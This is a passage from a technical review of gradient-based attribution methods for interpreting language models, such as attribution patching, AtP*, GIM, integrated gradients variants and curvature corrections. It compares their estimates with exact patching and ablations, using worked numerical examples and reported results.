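Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who wrote *AtP*, correct this by computing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for what follows. For queries, the steps are:

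1. Run the model on the altered prompt and store its queries.
2. Run it on the original prompt, store its keys and attention weights, and make the usual backward pass to get the gradient at each attention weight.
3. Combine the altered queries with the original keys and apply the softmax, which gives the weights that each patch would really produce.
4. Subtract the original weights, multiply each difference by the gradient at that weight, and add up the results.

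In the example, this gives the correct 2.6. For keys, the method replaces one key at a time and recomputes the weights for all the queries that use it. The computation needed to do this directly grows with the cube of the prompt's length, but a rearranged version needs no more than ordinary attention. Correcting every query and key takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The correction applies only when the scored component is itself a query or a key. If an earlier neuron affects the answer by changing a query, its gradient still passes through the saturated softmax, so the score can still miss its effect.

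### Cancellation between paths

A score can also be near zero when no part of the model's response is flat, because effects along different paths can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the margin by 5 directly, but also activates later components that lower it by 4.5. Its total effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

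The remedy in *AtP*, called *GradDrop*, disturbs this balance. For each layer in turn, it sets to zero the gradient that passes back through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, then scores every component with the altered gradient. It averages the absolute values of each component's scores and multiplies the result by L/(L − 1), where L is the number of layers. This factor compensates for the one score that is zero because the component's own layer was blocked.

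Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives a score of 5, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.05. The final score is (5 + 22 × 0.05)/23 = 0.27. This is still too low, but it is about five times the original estimate and may be enough to get the component tested by exact patching.

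GradDrop requires a backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation. Its score also has no sign, so it can only help choose which components to test.

Kramár and colleagues tested both remedies, together called AtP\*, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. In the largest model, ordinary attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys that exact patching showed to be important. Replacing many of these greatly changed the attention weights, as one would expect from saturation. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement in attention components.

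GradDrop mainly recovered a few neurons that would otherwise have been missed. For two of the three most important, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so other paths must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation was between indirect paths. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs of prompts, because a close cancellation on one pair usually doesn't recur on the next. Since AtP\* can still miss components, Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the low-ranked ones, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they have overlooked.

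### Attention divided between similar positions

Attention gradients can vanish even when no weight is close to one. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues give the example of a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the first position's attention score moves the weight to the second, which supplies the same information, so the output stays the same. In general, if wⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the target's gradient at that weight, then

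gradient at attention score j = wⱼ × Σₖ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The differences in brackets are zero when the positions that receive attention all contribute equally. Computing the softmax exactly doesn't help, because changing one score really has no effect. You would have to change both scores to see that the head needs the information. A later section discusses what this redundancy means for ablation.

Edin and colleagues' method, *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), estimates the joint effect. It divides the attention scores by 2 before the softmax, but only on the backward pass. This makes the weights more even, so positions with different contributions count for more. For example, if the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and gⱼ is 1, 1 and 0, the gradient at each of the first two scores rises from about 0.005 to 0.015. GIM also treats the factor that rescales the residual stream as a constant,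 and halves gradients where two numbers are multiplied, as relevance patching does.

On the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, GIM had an average circuit performance ratio of 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching. But on the circuit-model distance, which uses absolute scores, GIM was about as good as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from getting more of the signs right. They acknowledge that GIM assumes an intervention will affect all similar positions together, which is not always true.

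### Why integrated gradients is only a partial cure

Integrated gradients handles the ReLU example correctly although half of its path is flat. Where every gradient is zero, the path adds nothing to the score, and the average includes those zeros. Problems arise where the target is flat but the individual gradients are not zero. If one component's contribution rises by 5 there and another's falls by 5, the target doesn't change and completeness still holds, but both components get large scores.

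*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured saturation in three image classifiers, using 2,500 photographs. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. On average, the Inception-v3 classifier reached this point after 28% of the path and VGG-19 after 49%. The rest of the path accounted for only 10% of the total change, but its scores were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large overall as those from the steep part.

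At least some of what the flat part of the path contributes to the scores seems to be noise, although large opposing scores could be genuine, since parts of an image can support and oppose the same label. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in the order of their scores, and compared the effect of starting from the top with that of starting from the bottom. For Inception-v3, the difference was 0.28 with scores from the steep part, 0.16 with scores from the flat part and 0.25 with scores from the whole path. Scores from the flat part also changed more when slight noise was added to the image. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the path before trusting the scores, which is equally easy to do for a margin.

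Their fix is to stop at the 90% point. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) replaces the cutoff with gradual weighting. It multiplies the gradient at each point by the rate at which the target is changing there, so flat stretches count for little. It also takes more sample points where the target changes quickly. For one image, 31 of the 50 points fell in the first fifth of the path. In tests that inserted or deleted pixels, the method did better than ordinary integrated gradients and three other variants on three ImageNet models.

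This weighting has a serious drawback for yes-or-no decisions, because the scores add up to the average squared rate of change, which can't be negative. If the margin falls steadily from 2 at the baseline to −2 at the actual input, the total is still positive, even though the push is toward no. The weighting also breaks completeness. In the ReLU example, the weighted score is 2, although the function rises by only 1. Walker and colleagues state that the method keeps the axioms of integrated gradients, but their formula does not satisfy completeness.

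Zhuo and Ge's method, IG², changes the path instead. It starts at the actual input and repeatedly steps in the direction that most quickly makes the model's internal representation resemble that of a reference input with a different label. The output begins to change at once, so the path avoids long flat stretches. The path's endpoint becomes the baseline, so the scores compare the actual input with one the procedure constructed rather than with the reference the researcher chose.

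*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to circuits in language models. For one edge in GPT-2, on the task of choosing between two names, gradients were close to zero over the first and last fifths of the EAP-IG path. With only five sample points, few fall on the steep part. EAP-GP moves from the original activations toward the altered ones by repeatedly reducing the difference between the model's current output and its output on the altered prompt, then averages the gradients along this route. On six tasks, it improved circuit faithfulness by up to 17.7% over earlier gradient methods.

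The path is no longer straight, but the score still multiplies this average by the difference between the two activations. The score is therefore not a true path integral, and completeness doesn't hold even in principle.

Elimadi tried EAP-GP in 2026 on two versions of GPT-2 small and got much worse results than with EAP-IG. He measured circuit performance on the name task as he kept more of the highest-scoring edges, then computed the area under the curve. The areas were −0.97 and −0.70 for EAP-GP, compared with 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG. Building the circuits differently did not change the outcome. No public code was available, so Elimadi wrote his own version, which used one shared path for all the edges, and he can't rule out a bug. The result is weak evidence against EAP-GP, but the reported gains still lack independent support.

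### Does saturation matter in current language models?

A saturated softmax has a small gradient, but researchers disagree about how often this hides something important in practice. Edin and colleagues consider vanishing attention gradients a major reason gradient methods fail in language models. They found the pattern of similar positions in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds they chose for similarity and importance, and don't measure how much each case distorts the final ranking.

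Their own experiments suggest that the distortion is often small. They removed each of GIM's modifications in turn and scored the words of the prompt instead of internal components. One of the datasets was BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The measure of success was how much the output changed when they removed the highest-scoring words. Averaged over five models, the results were:

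| Version of GIM | Average effect of removing the top words |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.66 |
| Without the softmax correction | 0.66 |
| Without the constant rescaling factor | 0.47 |
| Without halving the gradients of products | 0.31 |

A second measure, which tests whether the highest-scoring words are enough to keep the answer the same, did get slightly worse without the softmax correction. But the other two corrections mattered far more on both measures, so most of GIM's advantage on these questions doesn't come from correcting for attention saturation.

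*Whose Effect Is It?* gives further evidence that attention saturation may matter little for ordinary patching. When a whole internal state was patched with the attention weights held fixed, 90% of the effect remained. The attention weights mattered much more when the patch was along a direction trained to change the answer. Such a direction can produce the large change in attention scores needed to activate a nearly unused position.

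*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that attribution patching failed completely in small models, from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m. After training had converged, the scores correlated negatively with the measured effects of patching. The paper links this to gradients that had become too small to be informative, and uses integrated gradients instead.

Hanna and colleagues also found that when GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject, ordinary edge attribution patching gave too low a score to the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer. No circuit could work well without that edge, and the method's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG included the edge, but its estimates of individual effects were not consistently closer to exact patching. It mainly did better at ranking the few most important edges correctly. This would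 be expected if saturation severely affects a few components and leaves most scores roughly unchanged.

The risk is therefore greatest for queries and keys, for targets based on probability or loss when the model is confident, and for single pairs of prompts, where a near-cancellation can't be averaged out over other pairs. Kramár, Edin, Hanna and their colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, so their experiments don't show whether saturation is more or less common in the much larger models now in use.

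## How closely do the scores match real interventions?

A gradient-based score can agree with an exact intervention in size, in rank or in sign. Suppose exact patching shows that three components contribute 4, 2 and −0.5 to the margin:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | – |
| Method A | 2 | 1 | −0.25 | Every size is half of what it should be |
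| Method B | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 | The sign of component 3 |
| Method C | 2.5 | 2.8 | −0.5 | The order of components 1 and 2 |

Method A has a correlation of 1 with the exact contributions, because correlation ignores a constant factor. Its scores are good enough for choosing which components to patch exactly, since that requires only the right order. We need the right sign to tell whether a component pushes the answer towards yes or no, and the right size to predict whether removing it would change the answer. With a margin of 0.5, removing a component turns a yes into a no only if it contributes more than 0.5.

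### An early comparison

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared their edge scores with exact patching in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. A straight-line fit to the scores accounted for 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R-squared = 0.27) and had a slope of 0.531. The low slope mostly reflects scatter. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27 = 0.52, so the ratio is about 1, meaning the scores were about as spread out as the exact effects. Syed and colleagues instead took the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

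The scores clearly overestimated the effects of a few edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activations on these edges from their original to their altered values, the target changed quickly at first and then more slowly. The scores were too large because they extrapolate from the initial rate of change.

Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking edges by their scores recovered known circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges exactly. Recovering a circuit requires only that its edges score higher than the others. On the task of choosing between two names, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. However, earlier researchers found these circuits by hand, and Syed and colleagues point out that such circuits are imperfect standards.

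### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang, in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts. If δ is the change in a component's activation, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) = gradient × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + remainder

The first term on the right is the attribution-patching estimate. The curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. For the neuron in the earlier examples, with M(a) = 0.4 + 0.5a − 0.05a², the gradient at a = 2 is 0.3 and the curvature is −0.1. Setting the activation to zero makes δ = −2, so the gradient term is −0.6 and the curvature term is ½ × (−0.1) × 4 = −0.2. They add up to the exact change of −0.8, with no remainder because the curvature is constant.

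If the curvature changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L|δ|³/6. Halving the change in the activation, δ, divides the curvature term by four and this limit by eight.

Zhang and Wang found that estimating the error from the component's own curvature doesn't work. For a neuron that applies a curved activation function f to its input z, this curvature is the second derivative f″(z), which is easy to compute. In three model families, the curvature of the target was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the scores with f″(z) produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

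The chain rule shows what the shortcut leaves out. If g is the target's gradient at the neuron's output and G is its curvature there, then

curvature with respect to z = g × f″(z) + G × f′(z)²

The factor g varies in size and sign across neurons, and G depends entirely on the later layers. Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, not the component itself. This must be true for attention heads, because Zhang and Wang scored each head's output, which the model adds to the residual stream without passing it through another nonlinear function.

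For neurons, though, their own measurements suggest otherwise. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35% for patches to a neuron's input but only 6% for patches to its output. Only the activation function lies between the two, so it must cause most of the error, even though f″(z) alone doesn't predict the error's size.

### Correcting scores with the curvature

For an activation with many entries, the curvature term is ½δᵀHδ, where H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of all second derivatives. The full matrix would be enormous, but only its product with δ is needed. This *Hessian-vector product* takes three steps:

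1. Compute the gradient as usual, but keep the record of how it was calculated.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ and add up the results, which gives a single number.
3. Make a second backward pass from that number. The result is Hδ, and multiplying it by δ and halving gives the curvature term.

The whole calculation took about 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching. Zhang and Wang describe saving time by doing the calculation for all components together. Every component then has its own δ in step 2, so each component's result also includes its interactions with the others. In the earlier example M = ab, with a = 3, b = 2 and zero baselines, the ordinary score of 6 equals the effect of removing a alone. The joint correction would change this score to 3, the share that integrated gradients gives.

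The curvature term can also help identify estimates that may be wrong. The *reliability score* is the absolute value of the curvature term divided by that of the first-order estimate. For the neuron above, it is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. A value near 1 means that the curvature could cancel the estimate or reverse its sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all the components, and only 36% of those were that far off. The reliability score is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to recheck than for proving them wrong. On the names task in GPT-2, correcting only the components that scored above 0.1 achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation.

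If δ is large, the correction can be split into several equal steps, with a new gradient and curvature at each. The limit on the remainder then falls with the square of the number of steps. Zhang and Wang tested one and five steps with the log-probability of the correct answer as the target. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

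| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |

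Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time, so Llama-3.1-8B would need 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days per task on one GPU. A single correction step took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

In the last row, one correction step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes in activation too large for a second-order approximation. For example, if the target rises by 1 − exp(−3t) as t goes from 0 to 1, the total rise is 0.95. The gradient at the start is 3, so the first-order estimate is also 3. The curvature there is −9, so one correction step gives 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which is further from the true value and has the wrong sign. Five steps give 0.88.

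Curvature can't fully explain the errors, however. With enough points, integrated gradients for a single head should converge on the exact patching effect. On the names task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. Since adding points didn't reduce the error, it probably has some other source, and the persistent errors on factual questions may too.

The correction can matter for individual heads even when the overall ranking is good. In GPT-2, a layer 4 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. A search that kept only the 20 highest-scoring heads would have missed it without the correction.

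Across a whole task, scores can also rank heads well but get the sizes of their effects wrong. The highest rank correlation that Zhang and Wang report for attribution patching was 0.72 (Kendall's tau), for factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, but the scores of the top heads on that task were off by more than half of the range. GIM, which did well at finding circuits in the previous section, raised the error on GPT-2's names task from 18% to 55%. GIM estimates joint effects, so it can be useful for building circuits even if it poorly predicts the effect of patching one head.

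### Taking the gradient at the midpoint

Another way to remove the curvature term is to take the gradient halfway between the baseline and the actual activation. In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this leaves only an error of third order when the patch replaces the whole state at one location. If m is the midpoint, then

M(m + δ/2) − M(m − δ/2) = (gradient at m) × δ + third-order error

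The activation and the baseline are equally far from the midpoint, so the curvature adds the same amount at both and cancels in the difference. For the neuron with activation 2 and baseline 0, the gradient at 1 is 0.4, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is the exact contribution. On the exponential curve above, the midpoint estimate is 0.67, much closer to the exact 0.95 than the first-order estimate of 3.

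Averaging the gradients at the two ends also cancels the curvature term. For the neuron, the average of 0.5 and 0.3 is again 0.4. This may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found that averaging the gradients at two unmixed prompts worked about as well as using five mixtures.

Using the midpoint saves no compute when components are scored one at a time, because each component needs its own forward pass with its activation set halfway, and exact patching also takes only one forward pass per component. The method is more useful for dividing the effect of one large patch among the many directions in a state, since a single gradient is enough to score every direction.

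But the cancellation applies only to the patch as a whole. In the example M = ab, the midpoint gradient gives a and b scores of 3 each. Their total of 6 is exactly the effect of removing both, but removing either one alone also lowers the target by 6.

### Correcting scores with a few exact measurements

The errors of attribution patching often follow a pattern, and a few exact measurements may be enough to reveal it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues published a method based on this idea in October 2026.

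On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. The method ranks the components by the size of their scores, divides them into eight equal groups and patches a few components from each group exactly. It then adds the median error of this sample to every unmeasured score. It uses the remaining budget to exactly patch the components with the largest scores.

Using the median rather than the mean matters because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.9, their median is 0.03 and their mean is 0.20. Adding 0.20 to thousands of scores would make most of them less accurate. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

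With 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the method reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to patch the highest-scoring neurons exactly. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The target in these experiments was the difference between two logits, as in a yes-or-no margin. The correction adds the same number to every unmeasured score, so it makes their sizes more accurate but can't change their order.

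The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons, which they were already patching, the error rose in eight of the nine settings and nearly doubled on one task.

The error in a component's score tends to be similar across prompts, so a researcher can measure it on calibration prompts and add its mean to the component's average score on new prompts. On factual questions, this correction reduced the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads by 75% in one 7-to-8-billion-parameter model and 79% in another. But when Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between names, the correction raised the error by 52%. The calibration used the prompts where each component's score was largest, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the errors on those prompts were not typical.

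The calibration also adds computation, so where the correction helped, it used less computation overall than exact patching only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts. For yes-or-no questions, one would also have to check which answer the errors favour. An error that always favours the correct answer changes sign between questions answered yes and questions answered no, so a fixed-direction correction averaged over both would miss it.

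### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers often choose sparse autoencoder features whose activations vary with the model's behaviour, without using gradients. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well this method predicts the effects of interventions. They used four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks, including factual recall and arithmetic.

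For each feature, the gradient and a linear *probe* were used separately to predict how ablation would change the log-probability of the answer. The probe was a regression of the model's output on the feature's direction at the last position in the prompt. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

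The probe scores worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Many features are active only earlier in the prompt, so a probe that reads the last position predicts that removing them will have no effect. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, this kind of problem affected about a third of the features that one observational method selected.

A probe can fail even when it reads the right position. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but only the second affects the output. A regression on the first feature predicts a strong effect, but changing that feature alone doesn't change the output. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observations on ordinary prompts don't determine the effect of an intervention that moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally. Gradients supply the missing information because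 they come from the model itself.

The gradient predicted the effects of small interventions more accurately than those of large ones. When Guo and colleagues added small amounts of a feature, the median ratio of the actual effect to the predicted one was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. When they added as much as the feature's highest observed activation, the predicted sign was still right for nearly all features. At five times that amount, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

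Picking the single most important feature was harder. In 16 of 28 cases, the gradient identified which of the features preselected for a task had the largest effect at the highest observed activation. The statistic used to preselect the features identified it in three cases, and the size of the probe's coefficient identified it in one.

Some autoencoders add a discontinuity that no gradient can predict. A *TopK* autoencoder keeps only the k features with the largest encoder values and sets the others to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK autoencoders on consecutive layers of small Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept. A feature that enters the selection jumps from zero to a value near the selection cutoff.

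A first-order prediction that keeps the original selection misses these jumps. In one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, its median error was 73.9% of the size of the true change in the features. Li reduced this to 12.1% by adding the predicted change to every encoder value and then applying the cutoff again. However, the corrected feature values predicted the intervention's effect on the model's choice of verb form less accurately. When features enter or leave the selection, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes more than the model's own activations do, so a more accurate prediction of the features can give a less accurate prediction of the model's answer.

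### Importance and direction in a binary decision

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained two classifiers to predict whether film reviews from the SST-2 dataset were positive or negative. Both used features from a sparse autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. The linear classifier was right about 76% of the time, and the small neural network about 74%.

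Xie and Al-Moubayed then scored each feature's contribution to the classifier's output with three methods: integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the activation's difference from the baseline, and SHAP, which is based on averaging an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. All three used average activations as the baseline. For the interventions, they added a fixed amount of one feature at the last token of the review and measured the change in GPT-2's own logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

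They tested importance and direction separately. Importance is the rank correlation between the absolute scores and the absolute effects, and direction is the rank correlation between the signed scores and the signed effects. The results for 116 features were:

| Classifier and score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear, classifier weight alone | 0.10 | 0.41 |
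| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network, gradient × difference | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods are identical for a linear classifier. Only the direction of the classifier weight and the importance correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For the neural network, the methods agreed much more closely with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the interventions, so agreement between methods is not good evidence that they are right.

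Averaging across reviews may be the main reason the scores predicted the direction of effects poorly. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the test reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so this difference is mostly noise, and so is the sign of the score. The weight alone doesn't contain this noise, and it predicted the direction of the effects better than any other score.

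Scores for individual reviews avoid this averaging. In a second test, which ablated features that were active in the review, the per-review SHAP scores had directional correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 for the two classifiers, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. But the averaged scores did better on importance for the neural network, with 0.37 against 0.08.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences with a known difference, either by adding a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or by deleting the one word that expressed a sentence's sentiment. They then measured how well the scores separated features whose activations had changed from randomly chosen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions.

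Their explanation is that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features. A simpler explanation may be that the baseline is each feature's average. The features that responded to the word are probably inactive after the deletion. Most features are inactive in most reviews, so an inactive feature is already close to its average and gets a score near zero.

The study's most important limitation is that its scores explain the classifiers, while its interventions test GPT-2. For the linear classifier, the gradient is exact, so curvature can't explain the weak correlations. The classifier may use the features differently from GPT-2. Guo and colleagues computed gradients through the language model itself and used the same target for the scores and the interventions, and the signs nearly always agreed.

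### A model in which the scores fail

Attribution scores don't always match the effects of real interventions closely, even when both use the same model and target. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined two models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, such as by changing "left" to "right", and compared attribution patching with exact patching of the attention output in selected layers. The target was a loss that measures how far the predicted movement is from a demonstrated one.

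In GR00T N1.7, the scores closely followed the exact effects, with a correlation of 0.946. In the other model, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero, and the rank correlation was just as low.

The errors in π0.5 were especially serious for reversed directions. In four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching gave effects between −0.05 and −0.35. The predictions had the wrong sign and were far too small in magnitude. Without the reversed directions, the rank correlation rose to 0.25, which was still not significant.

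Wulff and Cangelosi suggest saturation or a threshold may be responsible. The two models also receive the instruction differently. GR00T N1.7 has separate attention layers for the instruction, while in π0.5 the part that plans movements shares its attention with the part that processes language. But the models differ in many other ways, and the study doesn't isolate the cause.

### What separates good agreement from poor

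The amount of the model that a patch replaces makes a large difference. Zhang and Wang measured the median error for several kinds of patch in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters:

| What the patch replaces | Attribution patching | After one correction step |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Output of a neuron | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Input to a neuron | 33–35% | 12–16% |
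| Output of a whole MLP layer | 46% | 16% |
| Whole residual stream | 42–45% | 14% |

Patching a whole layer usually changes the later computation more than patching one head. The curvature term grows with the square of the change, so errors should be larger for whole layers. Neuron inputs are an exception, because their error comes mainly from the neuron's own activation function. Tests of AtP\* showed that attention queries and keys have a similar problem with the softmax.

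A low median error can hide serious errors in the components that matter most. The median error for GPT-2's heads was about 5%, but on the names task, the error for the five most important heads was 18% of the range of effects. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, also using GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

The reliability of the scores may also depend on the layer. In GPT-2, the curvature changed several hundred times as fast in the first layer as in the last, so estimates for early layers should be less reliable. Wulff and Cangelosi found some of the largest discrepancies in the early layers of π0.5. But Zhang and Wang saw no such trend in Gemma-2-2B, so researchers can't assume that scores for late layers are reliable.

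Choosing a logit difference or a log-probability as the target had little effect on the error in the one direct comparison. For the inputs to neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 39% with the logit difference and 41% with the log-probability. The patches were small enough that the two targets behaved almost alike, but they wouldn't for a patch that turns a confident yes into a no.

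## If a score and an ablation disagree, which should be believed?

If the code is correct, an ablation measures how much the target changes under one particular replacement. A gradient score only estimates that change, so the ablation should be believed when the two disagree about it. But researchers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the component matters to the model's answers, and a single ablation can be a poor guide to that.

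A score and an ablation can also disagree because they describe changes of different sizes. In the earlier example of a sign that depends on distance, a small decrease in the activation raised the target, but setting the activation to zero lowered the target. A researcher who plans to delete such a component should believe the ablation, but should believe the gradient if the plan is to turn the component down by 10%.

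### Moving the margin without changing the answer

Removing a component turns a yes into a no only if it contributes more than the whole margin. Here are two components, each tested on its own set of four questions:

| | Margins with it | Margins without it | Average change | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component P, adds 2 | 6, 5, 4, −3 | 4, 3, 2, −5 | −2 | 0 of 4 |
| Component Q, adds 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, −3 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −3.3 | −0.3 | 3 of 4 |

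Component P moves every margin by a large amount but changes no answers, while component Q has less than a sixth of P's effect and changes most of the answers. The number of flips depends on both the component and how many questions are near a tie. When Bhatt and Ivanova subtracted a constant from the base Llama-3.1-8B's margins, its reading-comprehension accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, so at least 29% of its answers must have flipped.

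Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy can also credit one component with an effect that several share. Suppose the margin is 2.5 and three components each contribute 1 to it. Removing any two leaves the answer at yes, but removing the third changes it to no, so whichever component the researcher removes last looks decisive.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found that removing features lowered a model's margins but changed few of its answers. He trained a small sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, using the names task, and looked for features that respond when a particular name is the right answer. Removing one such feature lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67 when its name was the right answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Removing fifteen features together lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33. Removing the first feature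 lowered accuracy to 98.4%, and removing the other fourteen did not change it further.

Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways for the task, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. The ten most selective features each belong to a different name, so removing fifteen features may remove only one or two that are relevant to any given sentence. With an average margin of 3.71, a loss of 0.67 would usually leave the margin positive even if nothing else in the model could replace the removed feature.

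### Two components that do the same job

Redundancy can make the score and the ablation agree on a misleading answer. Let the target be

M = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

with a = b = 1 and zero baselines. This is the earlier target for which either component is enough, written another way.

The gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0, so a's gradient-times-activation score is 0. Ablating a gives M = 1 − (1)(0) = 1, so its effect is also 0. The same holds for b. For integrated gradients, both activations rise together from 0 to 1, and the gradient with respect to a falls from 1 to 0, averaging 0.5, so each component scores 0.5. Ablating both lowers M from 1 to 0.

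| | a | b | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-activation | 0 | 0 | – |
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Joint ablation | – | – | 1 |

A researcher who checked the gradient scores against single ablations would find perfect agreement and might discard both components. Agreement between the two methods is evidence that the gradient approximation is accurate, but it doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

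Ablating components in pairs isn't always enough either. If three components are interchangeable, removing any two still leaves M at 1, while integrated gradients gives each component a score of 1/3.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far a joint effect departs from the sum of the single ones:

effect of removing both = effect of removing a + effect of removing b + interaction

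| Target, with a = b = 1 | Removing a | Removing b | Removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In larger groups, every subset of two or more components can have its own interaction, so the effects of removing components one at a time don't determine the effect of removing the whole group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small on the names task. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit with those from an altered sentence lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads favored the right name while the circuit was intact, but favored the wrong one once the circuit's outputs were replaced.

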